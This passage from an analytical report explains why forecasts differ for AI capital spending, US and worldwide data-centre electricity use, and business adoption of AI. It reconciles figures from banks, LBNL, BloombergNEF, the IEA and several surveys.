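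This is a ceiling because it measures how much the companies could pay if they put all their cash into capital spending, leaving nothing for dividends or share buybacks, and investors kept buying bonds until the market could absorb no more. The companies may also be unable to spend the money. In September Goldman listed shortages of electricity, labour and memory chips as possible constraints, along with restrictions on building data centres. An expected value has to give weight to outcomes in which any of these factors reduces spending, so it must be below the ceiling.

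However, a ceiling based only on cash flow and bonds leaves out other sources of funding. Companies can issue shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $84.75 billion in June, or lease buildings that other investors paid for. Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026) reports that Goldman expects private infrastructure and property funds to provide more of the money.

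Financing also matters more than it did. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought that supply or investors' appetite would limit spending before cash flow did. Epoch AI has since found that the five companies' cash capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, trends that cross around the third quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in that quarter than their operations brought in.

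### The date of the forecast

Forecasts of capital spending change mostly in steps, when companies report results and revise their guidance. The consensus for 2026 was $465 billion before third-quarter 2025 results, $527 billion in December and $794 billion by August 2026. The consensus for 2027 rose by about $180 billion between June and September, and Morgan Stanley's global cloud figure rose by $170 billion over one round of results. The consensus for Microsoft's capital spending in the fiscal year to June 2027 rose by $60 billion between January and July, to $190 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

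Gartner's forecasts also rose through the year, but here the cause is easier to see, because the companies raised their own guidance. In Fitzgerald's table, combined guidance for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their October guidance implies roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter. At that pace, they would spend $820 billion to $900 billion in 2027. June's consensus of $920 billion, which includes Oracle, would leave room for hardly any growth beyond the fourth-quarter pace.

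News about capital spending arrives quarterly, so forecasts made weeks apart can be based on the same information. Morgan Stanley's late August figure, Goldman's September forecast and TrendForce's October forecast all came after the big companies' July guidance and before most of those companies updated it in late October. These three forecasts can be treated as if they were made in the same month.

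### One set of companies, one vintage

The table below shows the steps from TrendForce's forecast to June's consensus in billions of dollars, using Goldman's five companies as the common set. TrendForce's total for 2026 is $957 billion, and 60% growth brings it to $1,531 billion. The table leaves out the Chinese companies by applying the same growth rate to Goldman's 2026 figure of $800 billion for the five American ones.

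| Step | Change | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce in October, nine companies | | 1,531 |
| Leave out the four Chinese companies | −251 (companies included) | 1,280 |
| Replace TrendForce's forecast with September's consensus | −180 (remaining disagreement) | 1,100 |
| Go back to June's consensus | −180 (vintage) | 920 |

The highest published forecast in this comparison was 66% above the lowest. The gap falls to 16% when the forecasts cover the same companies and were made at about the same time. Morgan Stanley's forecast of more than $1.2 trillion and Goldman's of about $1.23 trillion before rounding are in between. S&P Global Ratings' $1.3 trillion forecast would be lower without SpaceX, by an unknown amount.

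The restated TrendForce figure is uncertain because it rests on the assumption that the Chinese companies account for all of the $157 billion difference between the 2026 totals. If TrendForce also has a higher figure for the American companies, its restated forecast should be above $1.28 trillion and the remaining gap wider. The consensus is rounded to the nearest $100 billion, which could shift up to $50 billion between the last two rows. Leases are the largest unknown, since Morgan Stanley's estimate of $195 billion for 2027 exceeds the remaining gap. If TrendForce counts leases and the analysts behind the consensus don't, the two forecasts may not disagree at all.

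The gap between Goldman's forecast and the consensus is firmer evidence of real disagreement, because the bank compared the two itself, in one note and for the same year. Goldman expected spending to grow 54%, while a consensus of $1.1 trillion implies growth of a little under 40%. Goldman and the consensus therefore differ by $100 billion or more on how fast the companies will build and what they will pay.

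Those two causes are hard to separate in dollar forecasts. TrendForce raised its growth rate from 50% to 60% partly because servers and components cost more and suppliers want payment in advance. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in July partly because AI chips cost about 20% more. But it attributed Alphabet's higher 2026 guidance to faster delivery of computing capacity, not to prices.

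## Why do forecasts of AI computing capacity and electricity use differ?

Forecasts in physical units avoid the problem of changing prices, but analysts use several such units for AI, and most published figures come without the assumptions needed to convert between them. For US data centres in 2030, published forecasts include 430 terawatt-hours (TWh), 649 TWh, 118 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), 148 GW and more than 180 GW. The 649 TWh and 148 GW figures are the same forecast in different units.

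### From chips to terawatt-hours

The most basic unit is the chip, but the number of chips can fall while their combined computing power rises. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research laboratory, forecasts electricity use from IDC's chip data. The report found that IDC's recent releases had cut forecast AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Yet IDC's revenue projections rose substantially during 2025, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. IDC had also changed what it counts as one chip, and now forecasts future high-end models as multiples of a single Nvidia product, the B300.

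An H100-equivalent avoids this problem by expressing computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. But it doesn't convert to electricity at a fixed rate. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, while Nvidia's later B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and has more than twice the computing power. A gigawatt of chips is therefore 1.4 million H100-equivalents if they are all H100s and more than 2 million if they are all B200s.

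Installed capacity is the power that a data centre can supply, in GW. Average draw, also in GW, is what it uses over the year, and the load factor is the second divided by the first. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running without a break uses 8.76 TWh:

electricity in a year (TWh) = installed capacity (GW) × load factor × 8.76.

A gigawatt can refer to the computing equipment alone (the IT load) or to the whole site, including cooling and losses in power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's energy use to the equipment's. Smith and colleagues expect the US average to be 1.36 in 2030, so 100 GW of equipment would need 136 GW for the whole site. They expect only 1.14 for data centres that run AI, because those sites use efficient liquid cooling. Developers also ask the grid operator for more power than the site will need, as a margin. On average, data centres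 use about half of this interconnection capacity.

AI's share of data centre electricity also depends on what forecasters count. In LBNL's forecast, AI servers use 55% of all data centre electricity in 2030. Including their cooling and power losses, at a PUE of 1.14, raises the share to about 62%. In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and found no agreed boundary for AI. Some analysts count only Nvidia's chips, while others add rival chips or some of the ordinary processors that also run AI models. Totals also depend on whether they include cryptocurrency mining. The IEA's 2024 estimate of worldwide data centre electricity use in 2022 was 350 TWh without it and 460 TWh with it.

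Analysts also confuse the electricity used by one year's new AI chips with the total used by all AI chips in operation. Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that the AI chips made in 2027 would use 85 to 134 TWh a year. Kamiya and Coroamă calculate that including chips made in earlier years brings the 2027 total to between 236 and 365 TWh. They conclude that the IEA probably mistook de Vries's figures for totals when it projected 90 TWh of AI electricity use for 2026.

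### Does 649 TWh agree with 118 GW?

LBNL's main forecast for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, which is an average draw of 74 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. In July 2026 the energy research firm BloombergNEF forecast 118 GW of installed capacity for the same year (*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). The two forecasts agree if the load factor, the average draw as a share of installed capacity, is 63%.

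Utility Dive, a trade news site for the power industry, described the 118 GW as electricity demand, as did a BloombergNEF analyst it quoted. Readers who take it that way will reach a much higher estimate of electricity use. A constant draw of 118 GW would use 1,034 TWh a year, 59% more than LBNL's forecast and more than the IEA expects for the whole world.

LBNL's figure covers the whole site, including servers, storage, networks, cooling and power losses, but excludes cryptocurrency mining. BloombergNEF's summary doesn't specify whether its capacity figure means IT load or the whole site. If it means IT load, the comparison should use only the average IT draw in LBNL's forecast, about 54 GW, and the load factor that reconciles the forecasts falls to 46%.

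BloombergNEF's capacity figures seem to cover the power used by the whole site. It forecasts that capacity will grow from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 194 GW in 2035, an increase of 147 GW. It also estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year, and that at this pace developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035. Ten years of grid connections at 10 GW a year would cover 100 GW of the increase, leaving 47 GW, close to the 48 GW of gas plants. BloombergNEF therefore seems to assume that each gigawatt of capacity needs a gigawatt from the grid or a power plant.

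A load factor of 63% is plausible but higher than recent figures imply. For 2024, the IEA estimated worldwide capacity at about 97 GW and electricity use at 415 TWh, a load factor of 49%. For the United States in 2025, LBNL's model gives 234 TWh and BloombergNEF counts just over 47 GW at the end of the year, a load factor of 57%. If the US load factor stays at 57%, the 118 GW that BloombergNEF forecasts for 2030 would use about 588 TWh, roughly a tenth less than LBNL forecasts. The remaining gap exists because LBNL expects electricity use to reach 2.8 times its 2025 level, while BloombergNEF expects capacity to reach 2.5 times its 2025 level.

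### Equipment multiplied by power

LBNL starts by estimating the number of servers. For each year, it adds new shipments to the existing stock and removes servers that have reached the end of their lives, which is five years for servers with AI chips. With this method, the number of AI servers grows from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030.

The next step is the average power of each machine:

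average power = utilisation × working power + (1 − utilisation) × idle power.

Suppose a hypothetical server is rated at 10 kilowatts (kW) and draws 8 kW when it works. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, which is 2 kW here. They assume 80% utilisation for servers that train models and, by 2030, 20% for servers that run finished models for users (inference). They expect training to take about a fifth of AI server power by then, so average utilisation is 32%. The server therefore draws an average of 0.32 × 8 + 0.68 × 2 = 3.9 kW. Over a year it uses about 34 megawatt-hours, or 39 after multiplying by a PUE of 1.14. A million such servers would use 39 TWh a year.

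The main advantage of this calculation is that readers can see and criticize every assumption. Its main weakness is the shipment forecast. Analysts can use orders to forecast shipments six months to two years ahead, but beyond that they estimate future revenue and divide it by a guessed average price. LBNL also assumes that all custom AI chips, such as those Google designs for itself, go to the United States, although Google rents out its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. LBNL does not model shortages of buildings or power, so it assumes that every chip shipped will have both.

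### What moves LBNL's result

Smith and colleagues reran the model with one part changed at a time, then with all the low or all the high values together.

| Run | Change | TWh in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | | 649 | |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds | 578 | −71 |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +15 |
| Shorter lives | AI servers last 4 years, not 5 | 590 | −59 |
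| Busier inference | Idle power is 30% of rated power, not 20%; inference utilisation is 30%, not 20% | 782 | +133 |
| All low values | | 521 | −128 |
| All high values | | 843 | +194 |

The way operators run inference servers matters most. LBNL's 2024 report assumed 40% utilisation for inference. Its new report halves that to 20% because industry experts said operators must keep enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves many idle the rest of the time. Nobody has published measurements that could confirm either number.

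The evidence conflicts on how much power idle servers draw. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support 20% of rated power, and a hardware architect at a chip maker agreed. Other experts suggested that commercial operators keep servers readier so they can answer users quickly, and that idle power could reach 50%. In the invented server, going from 20% to 50% raises average draw from 3.9 kW to 6 kW, about 52%. AI servers and their cooling use roughly 400 TWh in the reference case, so if all the servers idled at 50%, US data centres would use around 860 TWh, above LBNL's upper bound.

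LBNL holds server purchases constant in its shorter-lives run, so fewer servers are running in any year. It does not add purchases to cover earlier replacement because it reasons that today's orders already allow for how long buyers expect the servers to last.

The forecast assumes that all custom chips go to the United States. Since 15% more of them would add 15 TWh, all of them together account for roughly 100 TWh. If a third went abroad instead, the forecast would fall by about 33 TWh, or 5%.

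In separate runs, more custom chips and busier inference servers add a total of 148 TWh to the reference case, but the upper bound is 194 TWh above it. The other 46 TWh comes from combining the changes and from two changes that were not run separately: AI servers that last 5.5 years and training servers that are 85% busy. Smith and colleagues call the combined bounds a stress test, since all the factors are unlikely to reach their extremes together, and they assign the bounds no probability.

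Heavier use of inference servers raises electricity use by a fifth without adding installed capacity, because the same machines run at higher load. LBNL's estimate of the interconnection capacity that data centres will need is therefore 148 GW in both the lower-use and higher-use runs. Uncertainty about how heavily the servers are used matters little for planning how many power lines to build, but it matters for estimating how much gas power stations will burn.

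LBNL's assumptions also help show whether its forecast is compatible with BloombergNEF's. The AI servers in LBNL's reference case draw about 41 GW on average. If that is 39% of their rated power, as in the invented server, their rated power totals about 104 GW. That would leave only about 14 GW of BloombergNEF's 118 GW for conventional servers and cooling. Both forecasts can be right only if operators size data centers for much less than the servers' rated power. They have reason to, because one study in Kamiya and Coroamă's review found that chips under heavy load drew only 37% to 72% of their rated power.

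### Announced projects

BloombergNEF builds its base case by tracking the data centres that developers have announced, judging how likely each is to open and when, and adding up the capacity. The discounts it applies for risk determine much of the result, but the public summary does not include them.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the announced projects grew by 101 GW, and BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52%, from about 78 GW to 118 GW. The increase is hard to reconcile with its own figures on building times. Most of the new capacity comes from developers other than the hyperscalers, which take 8.4 years on average to plan and build a data centre, compared with 5.3 for the hyperscalers. A typical project that such a developer began in 2026 would open in 2034. The higher forecast for 2030 therefore depends on projects that were well under way before they were announced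 or that will move much faster than average, though BloombergNEF does find that building times are getting shorter.

The quality of the projects on the list matters as well as their number. Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which come to 87 GW. The typical project among those 100 is now 8.7 times as large as anything its developer had finished, up from 2.1 times a decade ago. Even so, the method has recently underestimated capacity. BloombergNEF forecast about 40 GW for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 16% higher.

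Utility Dive reports that outside estimates of US data centre capacity in 2030 span a range of about 100 GW, with BloombergNEF's base case in the middle and S&P's estimate at more than 180 GW. It also reports a Bank of America estimate that data centres could add roughly 125 GW of load in five years. Because that estimate counts only additions, it is comparable to the 71 GW that BloombergNEF expects to be added between 2025 and 2030, not to BloombergNEF's total of 118 GW.

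### Chip sales turned into power

BloombergNEF's second scenario estimates power needs from chips instead of buildings. It converts a forecast of AI chip sales by Bloomberg Intelligence, a sister research group, into power and allocates about 64% of it to the United States. If nothing else held construction back, the world would add 325 GW between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States.

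The base case is 63 GW lower than the chip scenario by 2033. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to limits on energy supply and says it could close in several ways. Operators might replace old chips faster, so that new ones take over existing space. More chips might go abroad, or buyers might order fewer than the sales forecast assumes. Developers might also build faster than they ever have. The true gap is wider, because the chip scenario excludes servers that don't run AI.

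BloombergNEF describes the 207 GW as capacity added since 2023, but Utility Dive presents it as total US demand in 2033. The base case's numbers support BloombergNEF's description. Subtracting the gap from 207 GW leaves 144 GW, while a straight line between the base case's totals for 2030 and 2035 gives roughly 160 GW in 2033. The difference, less than 20 GW, is about what the country might have had before 2023.

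BloombergNEF's chip scenario and LBNL's forecast both start by assuming that the chips sold will run. LBNL then estimates how heavily the machines are used to get electricity use in TWh, while BloombergNEF estimates only the capacity needed to house them. If power supply turns out to be the limit, both figures will be too high by similar proportions.

### Utilities' load forecasts

Power companies and grid operators base their forecasts on requests from data centre developers. Planners know that some of these requests are duplicates, but regulated utilities have little reason to be sceptical because they earn a return on what they build. The consulting firm London Economics International tested the forecasts against the world's supply of chips in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), which was commissioned by the Southern Environmental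 Law Center, an advocacy group.

For the test, London Economics added up the published forecasts for areas covering 77% of the US power system, using the low case where there was one, and got growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated the load each AI chip adds, including cooling, storage and networks, at about 1,500 watts in 2025, rising to 1,750 in 2030. Dividing the growth by the load per chip gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year. Finally, it estimated world production, which rises from 3.85 million chips in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030.

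If the utilities' forecasts were right, US data centres would need 90% of the world's new AI chips for six years. Since the United States has less than half of the world's data centre capacity, London Economics concluded that the forecasts were too high.

The last step is the weak one. London Economics called its supply estimate generous, but it counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and it applied growth rates for the whole semiconductor industry to AI chips, which were growing much faster. Smith and colleagues, whose data include custom chips, put AI chip shipments at 7 million in 2024 and 19 million in 2030. If shipments grow steadily between those years, about 78 million chips would ship from 2025 through 2030, while the utilities' forecasts require about 35 million. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in size, but it is enough to reverse the conclusion that there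 will be too few chips.

The argument about duplicate requests still holds because it doesn't depend on the chip count. The utilities' figures also still have a problem of scope. They start from less than 9 GW in 2024, when US data centres drew about 22 GW on average, so they must leave out most of the data centres that already existed. Their total of 65 GW for 2030 is therefore not comparable with BloombergNEF's 118 GW.

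The meaning of "power per chip" also varies between forecasts. London Economics uses 1,500 watts, which is the load a utility must be ready to serve. In LBNL's model, a server with four of the leading AI chips averages a little over 2 kW, or about 500 watts per chip before cooling. Confusing the two figures would make an estimate of the number of chips wrong by a factor of nearly three.

### Extending the trend in computing power

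Other forecasters measure computing power in H100-equivalents and are more interested in what AI developers can do with the chips than in how much electricity they use. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. The compute forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, projects nearly the same growth rate. In that forecast, the world's AI computing power rises from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, through both more chips and better ones.

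Extending a trend needs little data and allows for improvements that nobody has announced yet. But small differences in the assumed growth rate compound into large ones. Over five years, computing power grows by a factor of 64 if it multiplies by 2.3 each year, and by a factor of 32 if it doubles each year. The method also does not account for possible shortages of power, memory or money.

Computing power grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. If the 100 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, the chips alone would be rated at 70 GW, compared with less than 50 GW if they were all B200s. Forecasts that computing power will grow tenfold and that electricity use will triple can therefore both be right.

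### Worldwide forecasts for 2030

Kamiya and Coroamă found projections of worldwide data centre electricity use in 2030 ranging from about 210 TWh to 7,900 TWh. The forecasters' methods explained more of the disagreement than their employers did. The highest numbers came from studies that extrapolated an indirect indicator, such as internet traffic, over a decade or more. Traffic is a poor guide to electricity use because it is only weakly related to how much computing the servers do.

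The choice of method made a large difference even for a recent year, 2023. Studies that extrapolated from an indicator gave anything from under 200 TWh to about 2,000 TWh, averaging 790, while studies that multiplied the amount of equipment by its power use gave 210 to 500 TWh, averaging about 390. Kamiya and Coroamă found that equipment-based studies are of higher quality, but this partly reflects their own grading, which took the method into account. Their estimate of 300 to 380 TWh is better supported, because adding up regional studies and adding up 60 companies' reported electricity use gave similar results.

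The unit problem also appears in the review, which lists the Boston Consulting Group's forecast of 127 GW in 2030 as 1,113 TWh. That is correct only if the 127 GW is average draw. If it is installed capacity, a load factor of 50% would halve the TWh figure.

Recent worldwide forecasts are much closer together. In November 2025 Gartner forecast 980 TWh for 2030, and in April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh. The table adds LBNL's forecast for the United States.

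| Forecast | Covers | TWh in 2025 | TWh in 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 485 | 950 | 2.0 times |
| Gartner, November 2025 | World | 448 | 980 | 2.2 times |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | United States | 234 | 649 | 2.8 times |

The IEA and Gartner forecasts of total data centre electricity use in 2030 differ by only 3%, but the agreement is partly coincidental, because Gartner starts 8% lower and expects faster growth. They also measure AI's electricity use differently. Gartner forecasts that AI-optimised servers will use 432 TWh in 2030, nearly five times as much as in 2025. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple, and its figure covers everything in those buildings, not just the AI servers.

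The IEA's forecast has been stable for a year, but it rose sharply before that. Its late 2024 outlook projected 515 TWh for 2030, with a range of 405 to 685 TWh. By April 2025 the projection was 945 TWh, far above that range. The agency published a new World Energy Outlook on 19 November 2026, which includes *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), so anyone who needs its current projection should check there before using 950 TWh.

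Press reports also add errors. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that data centres would use about 3% of the world's energy by 2030, but the IEA's figure was 3% of electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy that people and firms use.

Most published forecasts of electricity use by AI alone are more uncertain than those for all data centres. Kamiya and Coroamă found projections for 2030 from about 200 to 900 TWh and judged 200 to 400 TWh the most likely. They checked the high end by estimating the cost of the chips. Using 100 TWh a year would take 11.4 million B200 chips running at full power all year, which would cost about $340 billion at $30,000 each. At that rate, 700 to 900 TWh would require more than $2 trillion of chips. They considered that unrealistic in March 2025, but budgets have since grown. IDC's July 2026 forecast of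 spending on AI servers and storage totals about $3 trillion for 2025, 2026, 2029 and 2030 alone.

The test assumed that the chips run all the time, so it doesn't make 900 TWh likely. On LBNL's assumptions about utilisation, the same chips would use less than half as much electricity. But the result does cast doubt on 400 TWh as an upper limit. LBNL forecasts that AI servers in the United States alone will use about 357 TWh in 2030, which is 83% of Gartner's figure for the whole world. The United States is unlikely to have so large a share, since Nvidia made more than half of its sales elsewhere in its 2025 financial year. Unless Gartner defines AI servers much more narrowly than LBNL does, one of the two forecasts must be substantially wrong.

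The same conflict affects forecasts of the world total. In early 2025 the IEA expected data centres to use about 430 TWh in the US and about 515 TWh elsewhere in 2030. Replacing its US figure with LBNL's 649 TWh would bring the world total to about 1,160 TWh, more than a fifth above the IEA's latest projection. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA used broadly the same method as they did, and attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips will ship.

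A newer shipment forecast explains some of that difference, but the IEA barely changed its projection in April 2026, even though investment had boomed and project lists had grown. It judged that worsening shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and advanced chips had made faster growth before 2030 less likely. LBNL leaves such shortages out. Its reference case has US electricity use growing by 29% in 2026, about twice the average annual rate that the IEA expects worldwide, so the figures for that year will be an early test of which forecast is closer.

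## Why do figures for AI adoption differ, and what does that do to forecasts?

Published figures for AI adoption in 2025 range from 18% to 88%. A forecast of adoption needs one of them as its baseline, and that choice can affect the result more than any assumption about growth.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares three US surveys. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that about 18% of firms used AI in December 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey, which economists run to track the labour market, found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives, found that about 78% of employment was in firms that used AI, also in November.

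Ramp handles card payments and bills for businesses, and its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* estimates from its customers' payments that 46.6% of businesses used AI in December. The highest figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *AI at work but not at scale* reports that 88% of the people it surveyed in 2025 worked for organisations that use AI. The survey is worldwide and a little older than the others, since its 1,993 participants answered in June and July, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*.

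| Figure | Who answers | What counts as use | Period | How answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (Census survey) | About 20,000 firms every two weeks | AI "in any of its business functions" | Last two weeks | Each firm once |
| 41% (worker survey) | 5,000 to 6,000 adults | Generative AI "for your job" | None stated | Each worker once, adjusted to match the population |
| 78% (executive survey) | 1,032 senior executives | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | Current use | In proportion to the firm's staff |
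| 46.6% (Ramp) | Nobody; Ramp reads payment records | A payment for an AI product or service | One month | Each customer once |
| 88% (McKinsey) | 1,993 people in 105 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Current use | A share of respondents, not of firms |

### Firms or staff

A firm-weighted rate counts each firm once, and an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff. The two can differ widely in the United States, where 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees but more than half of employees work for firms with 250 or more. In the table below, the shares of firms and employment come from Allen, and the adoption rates are invented.

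| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Invented adoption rate | Adds to firm-weighted rate | Adds to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 30% | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 60% | 0.5 | 33.7 |
| All firms | | | | 18% | 43% |

The same firms, with the same use of AI, can produce an adoption rate of 18% or 43%, depending on how the firms are weighted. The largest firms account for half a percentage point of the 18% rate and more than three-quarters of the 43% rate.

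The invented 60% for large firms is too high for the Census survey. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts adoption at 37% among firms with 250 or more staff in early 2026. Using 37% lowers the employment-weighted rate in the table from 43% to 30% and leaves the firm-weighted rate at 18%. Those rates are close to the real ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the survey's answers from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

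Weighting by employment explains about 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the executives' 78%. Allen thinks that differences in samples and in what the surveys count are probably the biggest reason for the gaps between the three surveys. The Census survey's employment-weighted rate suggests otherwise for the gap between the Census and executive figures.

The executive survey's figures support the same conclusion. Without employment weights, its rate is 69.4%, only about nine points lower than with them. This isn't the share of US firms that use AI, though, because 27% of the executives run firms with 250 or more staff, and fewer than 1% of US firms are that large. A rough correction assumes that adoption is the same in firms with 1 to 49 staff and firms with 50 to 99, which is roughly the pattern Allen describes, and that the rate for firms with 100 to 249 staff is halfway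 between that rate and the rate for larger firms. The two published rates then imply that AI is used by about 56% of firms with fewer than 100 staff and 92% of firms with 250 or more, or about 57% of all US firms. Even when both surveys count each firm once, the executives report three times as much adoption.

People often quote the 78% as a share of firms. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the four-country study that includes the US executive survey, reports that 69% of "businesses" across the four countries use AI, with the highest rate, 78%, in the United States. A software company using that US rate to estimate its potential customers would expect 780,000 per million US firms, compared with 180,000 if it used the Census survey.

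### Workers and the firms they work for

The worker survey's 41% is the share of workers who use AI themselves, so it isn't a midpoint between the two firm surveys. An employment-weighted firm rate counts all of a firm's staff if the firm uses AI anywhere, so it should be higher than the share of workers who use AI. The executives' 78% is higher, as expected, but the Census survey's 32% is lower.

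Part of the explanation could be that staff use AI without the firm having adopted it. Bonney and colleagues can check this, because the Census Bureau also asked firms whether their workers use AI in their tasks. Workers do so in 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. The worker survey also finds that 41% of workers use AI, but both figures can be right only if every employee at those firms uses it. The worker survey includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out, but they are too small a group to remove the conflict. Either many firms don't know that their staff use AI, or the worker survey finds too many users.

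Other surveys of workers give some support to the second possibility. Goldschlag's review of the available data, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, lists 2025 figures of 19% from Gallup, 21% from Pew Research and 36% from a team of academics. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), some of whom run the Real-Time Population Survey, report in *Mind the Gap* that its results for employment, hours, earnings and working from home agree closely with those of government surveys.

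Bick and colleagues also tested their own survey questions. Until mid-2025 they asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who had whether they used it. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some respondents to a version that skipped the first question, and more of those respondents reported using generative AI. The researchers suspect that some people had said they hadn't heard of it to finish the survey faster. Running both versions at once let them measure the difference and adjust the earlier results.

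Workers also differ in how much they use AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. By early 2026, Bick and colleagues estimated that 5.2% of all US working hours involved AI. Hours are a better starting point for forecasting demand for computing power, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much in the 41% as a programmer who uses AI all day.

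### What counts as use

People report more use when a survey gives them a list of technologies. In the winter of 2023–24 the Census Bureau added a supplement to its survey that listed 18 types of AI, and 8.8% of firms said they used at least one. On its standard question at the time, 5.0% of firms reported using AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the supplement covered the last six months and the standard question covered the last two weeks.

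The executive survey also uses a list. Two of its seven items are robotics and autonomous vehicles, which many people wouldn't call AI, and another is "other". Only 54% of employment is in firms that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Executives also answer a question about their own use of AI before the one about their firm, which Bick and colleagues think may lead them to confuse the two.

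But a list can't explain all of the difference, because the European Union's annual survey of firms' technology also has one, and it gives much lower figures. In early 2025 it found that 26% of German firms used AI, while the four-country executive study, with a similar list, found 65% in January 2026. For generating text, the figures are 9% and 46%. Employment weighting and nearly a year of growth account for some of the gap. The European survey asks for the person in charge of information technology, who should know whether the firm uses AI, though the executives' defenders argue that executives know their firms better than whoever fills in a government form. In the Census survey, about 10% to 11% of respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Even if all of those firms did, the Census rate would stay below 30%.

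Ramp doesn't count a firm whose staff use only free tools or personal accounts, so in that respect its test is stricter than any survey's. Its high figure must therefore come largely from which businesses are its customers. Ramp accepts that businesses that choose its software may be keener on AI than others. Goldschlag concludes that without reweighting, Ramp's data cannot show how many firms use AI nationally. Ramp blamed the Census Bureau's wording for the gap between their figures, but when the Bureau changed the wording, its rate rose by only about 8 points, compared with a gap of about 37.

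McKinsey's respondents also differ from the average firm. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's next survey, more than a third of the respondents whose employers could be sorted by revenue worked for organisations with over $1 billion a year. Such an organisation counts as using AI even if only one team uses it regularly. The share of organisations counted as using AI rose only from 88% to 89% by 2026, so there is little left to forecast. The share of those organisations that were at least scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%, which leaves room to grow.

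### The change of question in November 2025

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%.

The Census Bureau had interviewed firms about the old question, and Ramp quotes its findings. Some firms thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

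The effect varied by industry. According to Allen, the measured rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. Multiplying old figures by 1.7, the national ratio, would therefore overstate adoption in professional services and understate it in manufacturing.

The new wording also changed which firms seemed to be ahead. Under the old wording, firms with one to four employees had above-average adoption, and researchers described a U-shaped pattern in which the smallest and largest firms led. Under the new wording, the smallest firms are below average. Poleg finds in *AI adoption by firm size* that by August 2026 adoption rose steadily with size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. A forecast in which tiny firms lead the spread of AI would have depended on how one question was worded.

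### A conversion that failed

Before the new question was introduced, economists tried to predict its results. The European survey helped because firms report both whether they use AI and for which of seven purposes, including production. In early 2025 about 20% of EU firms used AI for some purpose and 4% used it in production. Countries with a high rate on one measure usually had a high rate on the other, with a correlation of 0.86.

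Bick and colleagues used the relationship between narrow and broad adoption rates across countries to estimate a broad rate for the United States. The narrow rate there was 7% in early 2025, counting firms that used AI in producing goods or services. Their estimate of the broad rate was 34%. In Europe the broad rate is about five times the narrow one, which would give a similar figure of 35% for the United States. The rate measured with the new question was 17%.

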